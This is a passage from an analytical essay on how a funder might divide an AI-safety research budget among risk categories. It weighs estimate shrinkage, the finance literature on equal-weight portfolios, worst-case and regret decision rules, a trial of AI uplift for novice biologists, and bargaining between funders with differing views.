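Misalignment loses its lead, and structural risks get almost five times as much money as before. The funder has learned nothing new about the risks and has only accounted for how unreliable her estimates are. If she trusted them even less, α would approach zero for every category, all the adjusted estimates would approach 10, and the budget would approach an even split. A proportional funder would therefore split the budget evenly if she thought her estimates contained no information.

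The weak point is the assumed standard deviation of 4 for the true harms. If the funder had instead believed that true harms vary with a standard deviation of 40, α for misalignment would have been 0.96 and its estimate would barely have changed. So the right amount of shrinkage depends on how different the risks are, which is what the critic and the defender of the even split disagree about. titotal points out that an evaluator never observes the true values, only estimates that mix real differences with errors, and that a badly chosen correction could make things worse. An extreme estimate needs less shrinking if a few risks are vastly larger than the rest, because it is then more likely to be genuine, and more shrinking if large errors are common.

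Shrinkage is easier in settings that produce a lot of data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) describes a version built for high-volume use, which reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in tests at Meta. People who work without such data, or who overlook the problem, often skip the correction. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identifies 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from a decade of the journal *Management Science*. Of these, 53 estimated the benefits of their recommendations by a method whose results are inflated by this kind of selection.

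Charity evaluators have the same problem, even though they have better evidence than AI safety funders. According to titotal, GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse because it believes its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces it. But it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because most of the case for deworming comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. A funder could apply similar discounts to AI risks, but would have to choose them by judgment.

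### Vivid risks and devoted specialists

Shrinkage deals with random error. It doesn't remove a bias that pushes one category's estimates in the same direction every time.

One such bias is salience, the tendency to give more weight to what is easiest to picture. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö list vivid presentation as a known cause of distorted evaluations. A rogue AI or an engineered plague is easier to picture than the slow weakening of an institution, so a board that has just seen a presentation on all three may underrate the third.

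Another possible bias comes from who becomes a specialist. Suppose that people's estimates of the chance of some catastrophe are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and that only those who put it above 10% choose to work on preventing it. The specialists' average estimate will be 15%, although the average among everyone who considered the question was 10%. If every field recruited like this, all the estimates would be 50% higher and each risk's share of the resources would stay the same. The shares would be distorted if a funder compared a field that people enter because they are worried with one that they enter for ordinary career reasons. Misalignment research may be an example of the first and computer security of the second. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is among AI researchers. Specialists also know more than other people, so a funder who heavily discounted their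 views would lose information.

People also underestimate, especially when they want a project to go ahead. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite findings that 90% of large transport projects run over budget, by an average of about 28%. A project's promoters benefit from a low estimate, and even people with nothing to gain tend to be overconfident. An AI company that wants to release a product has a similar reason to underestimate the harm the product could do, while a researcher applying for a grant has a reason to overestimate it.

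Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also tried to measure how much disappointment comes from biased estimates and how much from selection. They analysed 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure between 2000 and 2014, with up to 33 alternatives each. The chosen alternatives cost $2.77 billion more than expected in total, and only about 24% of this was due to systematic bias in the estimates. The rest came from choosing the alternatives that looked cheapest. The proportion could be different for AI risks, since these planners know far more about costs than anyone knows about AI catastrophes. But the result suggests that a funder with unbiased analysts would still need to correct for the effect of choosing by their estimates.

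### How much error can the critic afford?

If a critic overestimates one category by a factor of k and gets the others right relative to one another, the cost has a simple form. Let w be the category's true weight. With logarithmic returns, the benefit she loses compared with the best split is

D = ln(1 + w(k − 1)) − w ln k

and, as before, the share of the budget she wastes is 1 − exp(−D).

If three risks have true weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a critic who overestimates the first threefold weights them 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2 and divides the budget 67/22/11. D is then ln 1.8 − 0.4 ln 3, or 0.148, and she wastes about 14% of the budget. An even split wastes about 4%. Her split would beat the even one only if she overestimated the first risk by a factor of less than about 1.8.

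If the true weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same threefold overestimate wastes 12% and the even split wastes 18%. The critic can now overestimate the first risk by a factor of up to 4 before her split wastes more than the even one.

The table adds a more unequal case and, in its last column, a harsher test in which every estimate is wrong by the stated factor. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, and the column compares the average good that the two budgets do.

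| True weights | Waste from an even split | Break-even overestimate of the first risk | Break-even error if every estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 4% | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 18% | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 52% | 4,700 times | 12 times |

The more unequal the risks are, the less accurate the estimates need to be to beat an even split. If the risks are as similar as the Delphi panel's figures imply, overestimating the largest one by 50% would cancel the advantage of using estimates.

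The figure of 4,700 is less reassuring than it looks. Exaggerating a category that deserves 90% of the budget does limited damage, because doing so can divert only the remaining tenth from the others. Other mistakes are more dangerous. A critic who overestimated the middle risk in the last row by 20 times, or underestimated the largest risk by 19 times, would do no better than an even split.

If returns diminish more slowly, the contrast between the cases is sharper. Suppose they follow a power law in which ten times the money does 3.2 times as much good, and the relative values of the first unit of money are 2, 2 and 1. A threefold overestimate of the first risk then wastes 22%, compared with 7% for the even split. With values of 6, 3 and 1, the same overestimate wastes 9%. No overestimate of the largest risk would make the even split better in this case, because even putting all the money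 into that risk wastes less.

titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. An error factor of 12 is tiny by comparison, which seems to favour the even split even when the risks are very unequal. But the range measures disagreement between individuals, and the average of a large panel should be less erratic than its most extreme member. Much of the disagreement may also be about something that affects every category, such as how quickly AI will become more capable. An expert who expects slow progress will lower her estimates for both misuse and misalignment, which leaves the shares roughly unchanged.

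The critic and the defender can also compromise on a budget halfway between the critic's shares and equal shares. The next table adds that budget, with the same threefold overestimate of the first risk.

| True weights | Critic's shares | Halfway | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 13.8% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 12.1% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The compromise wastes less than either of the others in both cases. If the critic's estimates turn out to be exactly right, following them would have wasted nothing, while the halfway budget wastes 1% in the first case and 6% in the second. For a funder who doesn't know whether the critic's estimates are excellent or three times too high, that is a small loss to accept for protection against a larger one. Compromising is also a much better response to estimation error than abandoning the estimates altogether.

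### What happened when investors tried to beat 1/N

Investors have tested equal shares against estimated ones for decades. The best-known comparison is *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009). It tested 14 portfolio models, including Markowitz's approach and several refinements meant to reduce estimation error, on seven sets of market data. It used past returns to calculate each model's shares, then measured how the portfolios performed afterwards.

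None of the 14 strategies consistently beat the 1/N rule on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation), on the certain return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or on how much trading was required. The gains from choosing each asset's share well were smaller than the losses from relying on faulty estimates. Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's approach would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

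Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied that the estimates were at fault, not the optimising. Studies that favoured 1/N had typically projected expected returns from short stretches of recent history, which often gives implausible results because a stock that did well for five years may not do well for the next five. With longer histories, or even simple, plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios beat equally weighted ones on data not used to choose them. In 2025, Kritzman and colleagues argued that preferring equal weights amounts to claiming that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, also found that an investor needs only modest forecasting ability to benefit substantially from Markowitz's approach.

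The original data stopped in 2004, but the dispute has continued. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six updated datasets running to 2023. As in the original study, no strategy beat 1/N on every dataset and measure, but this time more strategies beat it on some of them. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this to more volatile markets.

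Their results for Markowitz's basic method depended heavily on the data set. On a set of industry portfolios, 1/N had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.22. The best mix in hindsight would have had 0.55, but estimating it from the previous ten years of data gave only 0.06. On another set, with 24 portfolios, the same method achieved 0.42 and 1/N only 0.19. Gelmini and Uberti also let the strategies use all the data available at each date instead of a fixed number of years. Even then, none systematically beat 1/N, which counts against one part of Kritzman and colleagues' reply. The replication didn't test the other part, because none of its strategies used an analyst's judgment about what returns were plausible.

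### Does the result carry over to AI risks?

The argument for equal shares seems to apply even more strongly to AI risks. If 250 years of data are barely enough to improve on equal shares among 25 assets, it seems unwise for a funder with no data on past AI catastrophes to try. Funders also get less feedback than investors, who learn each month how their portfolios performed. A foundation might fund work on misalignment for ten years without finding out whether the work prevented any harm.

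There is good reason to doubt the analogy, however, mainly because the assets in these studies were fairly similar. Most were portfolios of many companies, and Gelmini and Uberti note that this evens out the differences in risk between them. Competition among investors narrows the gaps further, because people buy an asset that looks underpriced until it no longer is. This is close to the case of weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, where equal shares lose little and even small errors cancel the benefit of departing from them. No market narrows the gaps between AI risks, so one could continue to have a hundred times the expected harm of another.

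The funder also has fewer numbers to estimate. An investor with 25 assets who follows Markowitz needs 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, while a risk-neutral funder with four categories needs four weights. Small errors in the investor's estimates can also produce very large bets, because the resulting portfolio may include extreme positions, such as borrowing one asset to sell it and buying more of another. The funder can't take a position like that, because it can't spend less than nothing on a risk.

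The defender of the even split can therefore cite the finance literature for a sound general warning, that a formula fed with poor estimates can do worse than no formula. But that literature doesn't show whether the estimates for AI are too poor to use, which depends on how they compare with the real differences between the risks. Kritzman and colleagues' reply is also relevant, because any estimate she makes will have to rest on the kind of plausible judgment that they thought could beat 1/N.

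### What one trial can change

She can also look for evidence. Researchers can't observe a catastrophe in time to prevent it, but they can test some of the steps that would lead to one. For example, someone with no training might misuse a chatbot to make a virus. This looked likely because language models had been beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help people in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had internet access, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety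 filters that screen dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it, a gain of 15 percentage points, but the trial showed no detectable gain.

That doesn't mean the true effect is zero, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the procedures. In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32 times.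 That would raise a success rate of 6.6% by about 2 percentage points, a seventh of what the forecasters expected. Even the top of that estimate's range, 2.35 times, would add only about 9 points.

The forecasters erred in both directions. They overestimated how many people would complete the core sequence, with or without AI. But the researchers had expected growing human cells to be hard for people without a teacher, and more than half of the participants without AI managed it.

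Suppose a funder gives misuse, misalignment and structural risks weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a quarter of the weight for misuse comes from novices making viruses. If she accepts the trial's estimate and reduces that part to a seventh, the share of her budget for misuse falls from 40% to 34%. Leaving the budget unchanged would waste less than 1% of it. The change is small because the trial corrects, by a large factor, only one part of the estimate for misuse, which also includes risks from trained biologists, hackers and propagandists.

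Even this cut may be too large. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier systems could do. Newer tools make fewer mistakes when analyzing genetic sequences, and those mistakes were one of the things that held the participants back. People are also getting better at using AI, whereas about 40% of the participants with access to it never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But the trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials, and never had to combine the steps into a single project. A funder should therefore treat the cut as temporary and pay for another trial when the models have changed enough to alter the result.

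### Keeping a team in every category

A funder who expects to revise her estimates has a reason to keep some people working on risks that currently look small. If new evidence shows that one of those risks is serious, an existing team can expand, while a funder starting from nothing may spend a year finding people. Suppose a year's funding for a small team would prevent 5 units of harm if spent elsewhere, and having the team ready would prevent 80 units if the risk turned out to be serious. The team is worth keeping if the chance of that is more than 1 in 16.

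In the model with logarithmic returns, guaranteeing every category a minimum share wastes little of the budget. Suppose a funder thinks the weights of three categories are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. She guarantees each at least 5% of the budget and divides the rest in proportion to the weights. If her weights are right, the guarantee wastes about 2% of the budget. If the smallest risk is actually 30 times as large as she thought, following her original weights would waste about 42%, and the guarantee reduces this to 18%. A realistic view of how wrong she might be is enough to justify the guarantee, without a special rule for worst cases.

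Raising the small category's share from 5% to 33% would reduce the harm from the mistake if it happened, but it would also take more than a quarter of the budget from risks that look far more important, every year until the evidence arrived. Categories also differ in how much a funder can learn about them. Researchers can randomise access to a chatbot and count how many people complete a laboratory task, but they can't run a similar experiment on whether a society becomes dependent on AI. A team working on structural risks may spend years building indicators before it can say whether the danger is growing, so the case for funding it must rest more on its ability to expand quickly than on the evidence it will produce.

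The top-ranked risk needs the most checking because it receives the most money and its estimate is the most likely to be too high. For this reason, titotal recommends extra scrutiny of the leading candidates. But if a funder checks only those, their estimates will tend to fall as she finds errors, while any errors in the other estimates will remain. A risk she has wrongly ranked at the bottom will stay there unless someone is paid to examine it.

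## Can an even split be defended without trusted probabilities?

Shrinking an estimate, or paying someone to check it, makes sense only if the estimate contains some information, and some critics of AI forecasting doubt that these estimates do. If they are right, a funder has no basis for calculating uneven shares, and equal shares may look like the only honest choice.

### The case against the numbers

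In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to someone who doubts it. She could count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. She could calculate the probability from a reliable model. This works for asteroids, because researchers can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of an AI system. Without precedents or a model, she can only give her own judgment and point to her record on other questions.

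A forecaster's good record is weak evidence of her skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score, and under another it would take about a trillion.

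The forecasts also differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the skilled forecasters put it at 1% or less.

Some of the people who supply the numbers are just as sceptical. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of doom at 10–20%. But according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes there is no standard method for calculating the probability.

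To set a budget, a funder also needs more than one overall probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of doom into four components, but its economists knew of no expert estimates for them. The Delphi panel's 24 figures are closer to what a funder needs, but none of them is for extinction alone.

### What this implies for a research budget

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these forecasts in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They acknowledge that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a foundation.

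They don't recommend an even split either. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), gives examples such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They generally reject compromise between people who fear a superintelligent AI and people who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies, because a measure that protects against one danger can make another worse. For instance, restricting access to powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate economic power.

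Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for research funding, where they call compromise "healthy". They want more money for questions that current safety research neglects, such as how criminals actually use AI. That supports funding several kinds of research, but it doesn't settle how much each should get. In May 2026, in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that a government needs a stronger justification when it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, or when the burden falls on people who aren't responsible for the harm. Research grants rarely restrict anyone, so a funder who uses rough probabilities to choose them doesn't have to meet that higher standard.

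Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who avoid them still make forecasts, only vaguer ones, such as calling a risk "negligible". She also raises the problem of dividing resources among asteroids, climate change and AI, and thinks a large body of speculative arguments for a big risk should affect the decision more than a solid argument for a tiny one.

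One of her examples is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that forecasting methods work in geopolitics, where forecasters learn from results, so the example doesn't rebut their argument.

Hickman's point about hidden forecasts is a bigger problem for the even split. With logarithmic returns, a funder who chooses equal shares because she distrusts probabilities is acting as if she believed the risks had equal weights, and she has no better evidence for equal weights than for any others. To defend equal shares, she needs a decision rule that doesn't depend on a single set of probabilities.

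### The worst-case rule

One such rule, called maxmin expected utility, starts from all the probability distributions the funder considers plausible. For each way of dividing the budget, she finds the lowest expected value that any of those distributions gives it. She then chooses the division whose lowest expected value is highest. The rule suits people who dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities to use.

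Suppose that spending the whole budget on misalignment would prevent between 1 and 11 units of expected harm, depending on which distribution is right, and that spending it on misuse would prevent between 2 and 6. If both figures could be at their lowest at once, the worst-case rule puts everything into misuse, because that guarantees 2 units, while misalignment guarantees 1 and an even split guarantees 1.5. Whether the rule favours an even split therefore depends on which distributions the funder counts as plausible.

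### The 1/N theorem

Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, consider an investor who has a best guess about how N investments will perform together. She also counts as plausible every joint distribution within a distance κ of that guess, so a larger κ means more ambiguity. The distance between two distributions, called the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance, is roughly the smallest average change in outcomes that would turn one into the other. They prove that as κ grows, the shares that minimise her worst-case risk approach 1/N each.

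The proof comes down to one equation:

worst-case risk = risk under the best guess + C × κ × ‖w‖

C is a constant that depends on how the investor measures risk, and ‖w‖ measures how concentrated her shares are. An adversary who could see how she has divided her money, and could move the outcomes up to κ from her best guess, would do the most damage by concentrating on whatever she holds most of. Pflug and colleagues prove that he can raise the risk by at most C × κ × ‖w‖, and they construct a distribution that raises it by exactly that much. Since ‖w‖ is smallest when all the shares are equal, an even split limits the damage best. The risk under her best guess doesn't change with κ, so once κ is large enough, limiting the damage matters more than anything she believes about individual investments.

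For example, suppose a risk-neutral funder has two options, A and B. Her best guess is that spending the whole budget on A would prevent 6 units of harm, and spending it all on B would prevent 4. Suppose the adversary can lower these two values by a total of κ. If she puts everything into A, he lowers A's value by κ, and she prevents 6 − κ units. If she splits the money evenly, lowering either value by κ reduces her total by only κ/2, so she prevents 5 − κ/2. With κ = 4, she would prevent 2 units by concentrating and 3 by splitting evenly. Here ‖w‖ is the largest share, and an even split is exactly optimal whenever κ is more than 2.

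Pflug and colleagues also cover other ways of measuring distance. If the limit is on the square root of the sum of the squared changes, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares, and the best split approaches equality without reaching it:

| κ | Best split between A and B | Worst case for the best split | Worst case for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 100/0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
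| 4 | 69/31 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 7.2 | 60/40 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 54/46 | −9.1 | −9.1 |

The theorem assumes that returns are proportional to spending, so it doesn't cover diminishing returns. The measure of risk must be convex, which means that mixing two portfolios is never riskier than the average of their separate risks. It must also depend only on the distribution of outcomes and give the same constant C for every portfolio. Two common measures qualify: the expected loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Plain expected loss also qualifies if the shares can't be negative. If the Kullback-Leibler distance is used instead, the proof doesn't guarantee that the best shares become equal.

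Pflug and colleagues tested the result on weekly returns from seven market indices between 2007 and 2010. When they measured risk by the average loss in the worst cases, an even split became exactly optimal at a κ of 0.026, well below the 0.0734 at which the theorem guarantees it. When they used the standard deviation instead, the best shares were close to equal even at low values of κ. They think this helps explain why an even split has done so well against more sophisticated portfolios, but they don't recommend it as an investment strategy in general.

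### From investments to grants

A donor who is deeply unsure about several causes could use the theorem to justify dividing her money about evenly. The theorem also seems to give people who feel too uncertain to donate a reason to do so. Keeping the money is one more option, and if its value is as ambiguous as that of the others, it should get only one share among many.

But keeping the money is probably less ambiguous than spending it. A foundation that delays a grant neither prevents nor causes harm, apart from what it loses by waiting. If keeping the money has a value of exactly zero, the funder has a reason to spend only while the worst case for her best split is above zero. In the table, it falls to zero at a κ of about 7.2, and from then on, under the worst-case rule, she should not spend at all. Her best split at that point is 60/40, which is proportional to her original estimates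 of 6 and 4. For any number of options, if the adversary's limit is on squared changes, the best split is more concentrated than a proportional one until the worst case reaches zero. It is proportional at that point and moves towards even only afterwards. A funder who is free to keep her money would therefore never reach the even split unless her original estimates were equal.

If the limit κ is on the total error, equal shares are easier to defend. An even split between A and B is optimal from κ = 2, and its worst case stays positive until κ = 10. This range is proportionally narrower when one option is much better than the other. If A is worth 600 and B is worth 4, an even split is optimal only above κ = 596, and its worst case is positive only below κ = 604. With three options worth 6, 3 and 1, the range runs from κ = 7 to κ = 10. Between κ = 3 and κ = 7, it is best to split the money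 equally between the two most valuable options and give the third nothing.

So a funder can't use the theorem to ignore severity altogether. To justify an even split, she has to doubt her estimates enough to cancel the difference between the risks, but not so much that she expects her grants to do harm in the worst case. That is reasonable for two risks of similar size, but if one seems a hundred times as large as the other, she would have to specify her level of doubt with implausible precision.

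### Unequal ambiguity

The theorem also assumes that an error of a given size is equally plausible for every option. Suppose instead that A's value could be off by twice as much as B's for the same amount of ambiguity. As κ grows, A's share then approaches 33% if the limit is on the total change and 20% if it is on squared changes, so the more ambiguous option gets less. Since the Delphi panel disagreed more about misalignment than about cybercrime, a funder who measured ambiguity by disagreement would move money from misalignment to cybercrime. People who defend a balanced budget by appealing to uncertainty usually don't want that result.

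The case for equal shares requires both equal ambiguity and a limit on the adversary that the categories share. If he can lower each value by κ separately, A is worth 6 − κ and B is worth 4 − κ. A is then better for any κ, so the funder should put everything into it. Equal shares become attractive only if she believes that her estimates are unlikely to all be badly wrong at once. That belief may be reasonable for unrelated risks, but an error about how fast AI will improve could affect her estimates for every category.

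Sometimes a funder knows the prospects of each programme fairly well but not whether they will fail together. A cautious funder might value a budget at its expected benefit minus half the standard deviation. Suppose programme A has a 50% chance of preventing 100 units of harm, and programme B has a 50% chance of preventing 90. A alone scores 25. If the two are independent, an even split scores about 31. But if the funder doesn't know how they are related, the worst case is that they succeed and fail together, and the even split then scores only 23.75. This kind of ambiguity favours concentration because, in the worst case, the standard deviation of a mixture is the weighted average of the two standard deviations, so adding the other programme can't improve on the better one.

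The even split also depends on the list of categories, because the theorem supports 1/N for whatever N options the funder starts with. It therefore gives partition dependence a mathematical form but doesn't remove it. If she divides misuse into three categories, the adversary must spoil each of them separately. That makes sense if she could be wrong about biological weapons without being wrong about cyberattacks. If she would be wrong about both for the same reason, the longer list makes her budget look safer without protecting it.

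### The worst case for what?

A funder could instead apply the worst-case rule to the total harm in the world, rather than to what her money achieves. Suppose one risk would cause 1,000 units of harm and another would cause 10, and all she knows is that each has a probability between 0 and 10%. Her budget could remove a tenth of either risk. In the worst case, both probabilities are 10%, and the expected harm is 101 units if she spends nothing. Spending everything on the large risk lowers this to 91, an even split to about 96, and spending everything on the small risk to 100.9. Under this version of the rule, she should therefore concentrate on the more severe risk, even though she has no trusted probability for either.

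If she cares instead about the worst case for her own contribution, both probabilities may be zero, in which case she prevents nothing however she divides the money. Neither version of the rule gives her a reason to split it evenly.

Another rule is to choose the split whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what a decision achieved and what the best decision would have achieved. Pflug and colleagues quote Markowitz explaining why he put half of his retirement savings in bonds and half in shares: "My intention was to minimize my future regret." With the earlier ranges of 1 to 11 units for misalignment and 2 to 6 for misuse, a funder could miss out on 9 units if she gives everything to misuse, or 5 if she gives everything to misalignment. Her largest possible regret is smallest, at about 3.2 units, when she gives 64% to misalignment and 36% to misuse.

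Unlike the plain worst-case rule, this one spreads the money, but the shares depend on the most good each option might do. With two options that might each achieve nothing, the shares are proportional to these upper limits. With more options, the rule can leave one out. Suppose the whole budget could prevent up to 6 units of harm if spent on a large risk, 3 on a middle one and 1 on a small one, and each grant might also achieve nothing. The best shares are then 67%, 33% and zero. The funder can tolerate neglecting the small risk because she could never regret it by more than 1 unit. She still has to guess the upper limits, and one extreme guess can send most of the budget to a single risk.

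### When the funders themselves disagree

Ambiguity is about what one person should do when she doesn't know which probabilities to use. A committee may have the opposite problem, with several members who are each quite sure of different ones. For example, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, because it expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within two to ten years. According to the two sides' later joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project still thinks that superintelligence could transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle such differences in worldview.

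Karnofsky's case for worldview diversification, in a 2016 Open Philanthropy post, includes an argument for situations like this. He imagines people with different fundamental values making an agreement behind a veil of ignorance, before they know how much money each will control. He thinks they would agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the rest should spend some of it on the causes that matter most to the others.

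The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose ten people each care about a different cause, and one of them, chosen at random, will control the whole budget. As in Karnofsky's ten-option example, giving a cause ten times the money does twice as much good. If the winner spends everything on her own cause, she achieves 2 units by her own standards and nobody else gets anything, so each person can expect 0.2 units before the draw. If they agree to split the budget evenly, each person gets 1 unit whoever wins. The winner gets half of what she could have had, but before the draw everyone can expect five times as much.

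The shares are equal in this example only because each cause has one supporter. If six of the ten cared most about misalignment, three about misuse and one about structural risks, the agreement with the highest expected benefit per person would give the three risks about 69%, 26% and 5%. Karnofsky didn't call for an even division here either, and suggested that the agreement might give more to neglected areas, where a large funder can have more effect.

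The argument also applies better to disagreements about values than to disagreements about facts. People who disagree about how much future generations matter may have no common measure of success, so sharing the money respects both views. But if two people both want to prevent as many deaths as possible, and disagree only about whether misaligned AI is likely to cause deaths, they have a common measure and could look for evidence that would change one of their minds, or average their estimates. Most disputes about AI risks involve both kinds of disagreement, and an even split treats both the same way.

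### What fixed shares leave undone

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere objects that a funder who gives each area a fixed amount every year will miss improvements that every party would accept. He argues that a funder's budget shows how she values one area's results relative to another's. If she funds a grant in one area and rejects an equally expensive grant in the other, she implies that the first is worth at least as much. When the quality of available grants changes from year to year but each area's funding doesn't, these implied values can contradict each other.

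Suppose a foundation gives a misuse team and a misalignment team $10 million each per year, and every grant costs $1 million. The numbers below are units of harm prevented. A unit of misuse harm and a unit of misalignment harm may not be equally bad, and the two teams may have no agreed way to compare them.

| | Weakest grant funded | Best grant rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, year 1 | 2 | 1 |
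| Misalignment, year 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Misuse, year 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Misalignment, year 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first year, the foundation keeps a misuse grant that prevents 2 units and turns down a misalignment grant that would prevent 6. That makes sense only if a unit of misuse harm is at least three times as important as a unit of misalignment harm. In the second year, the same reasoning implies that it is at most a third as important. If the misuse team gave the misalignment team $1 million in the first year and got it back in the second, it would prevent 2 fewer units in the first year and 6 more in the second. The misalignment team would prevent 6 more in the first year and 2 fewer in the second. Each team would prevent 4 more units of harm overall for the same money, without agreeing on which risk matters more.

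A defender of the even split could accept this swap, since each team still receives $20 million over the two years. The example does show that the split shouldn't be rigid within a single year. But a fair swap could also leave the totals unequal. If grants can be divided, the misuse team would still gain if it got back only $500,000, because half of the 6-unit grant would prevent 3 units of harm, more than the 2 units it gave up. The misalignment team would gain even more, so both would prefer this uneven budget to the original one.

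Sempere accepts that trading can fix the problem but considers it a patch. The terms would depend on each side's negotiating skill and stubbornness, so he would rather have the funder estimate the relative value of different areas and compare grants directly. He admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, but thinks a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could improve them for less than $10 million. His preferred solution therefore relies on the estimates that the even split was supposed to avoid. Trading requires each side only to compare grants within its own area and make a reasonable guess about next year's, so it doesn't need a common scale.

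### Where bargaining leads

If people with different views start with equal shares and are free to make deals, their final spending can be very uneven.

Two parties might pool their money for a project that neither would have chosen alone. Suppose one cares only about misalignment and the other only about misuse, and each has 50 units of money. Each unit spent on a party's favourite project is worth 10 to that party and nothing to the other. A unit spent on securing AI companies' computers is worth 8 to each, because it makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and for a misaligned model to escape. Each party gets 500 if they act separately and 800 if they put all 100 units into security. The combined budget then goes entirely to security instead of being split evenly between their favourites. With constant returns, two equally rich parties gain from this kind of compromise whenever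 each values the shared project more than half as much as its favourite.

Parties can also agree to stop working against each other. One funder might pay for a campaign to restrict the release of powerful models, and another for a campaign to keep them open. If the campaigns cancel out, the funders would do better to spend the money on something both consider even slightly useful. Good candidates would be measures that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early-warning systems.

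Parties who disagree about facts can also bet on them. Suppose one thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems will automate most AI research by 2030, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. Without accepting each other's probabilities, they can agree that whoever turns out to be wrong will transfer 20 of their 50 units to the other's cause. Each expects to gain 12 units (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20), and the budget will end up split 70/30 either way.

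Loans can make spending even more uneven, at least for a while. A party that thinks the next few years are critical for misalignment might borrow most of the misuse party's money now and promise to repay it later with interest. Nearly all the money could then go to one category for years, with the lender's consent. The lender takes the risk that, when the debt is due, the borrower will find a new emergency or will have lost its funding. Inside one foundation, management can record and enforce the debt. Independent donors would need a contract or a strong reason to protect their reputations, so they are likely to make fewer such deals.

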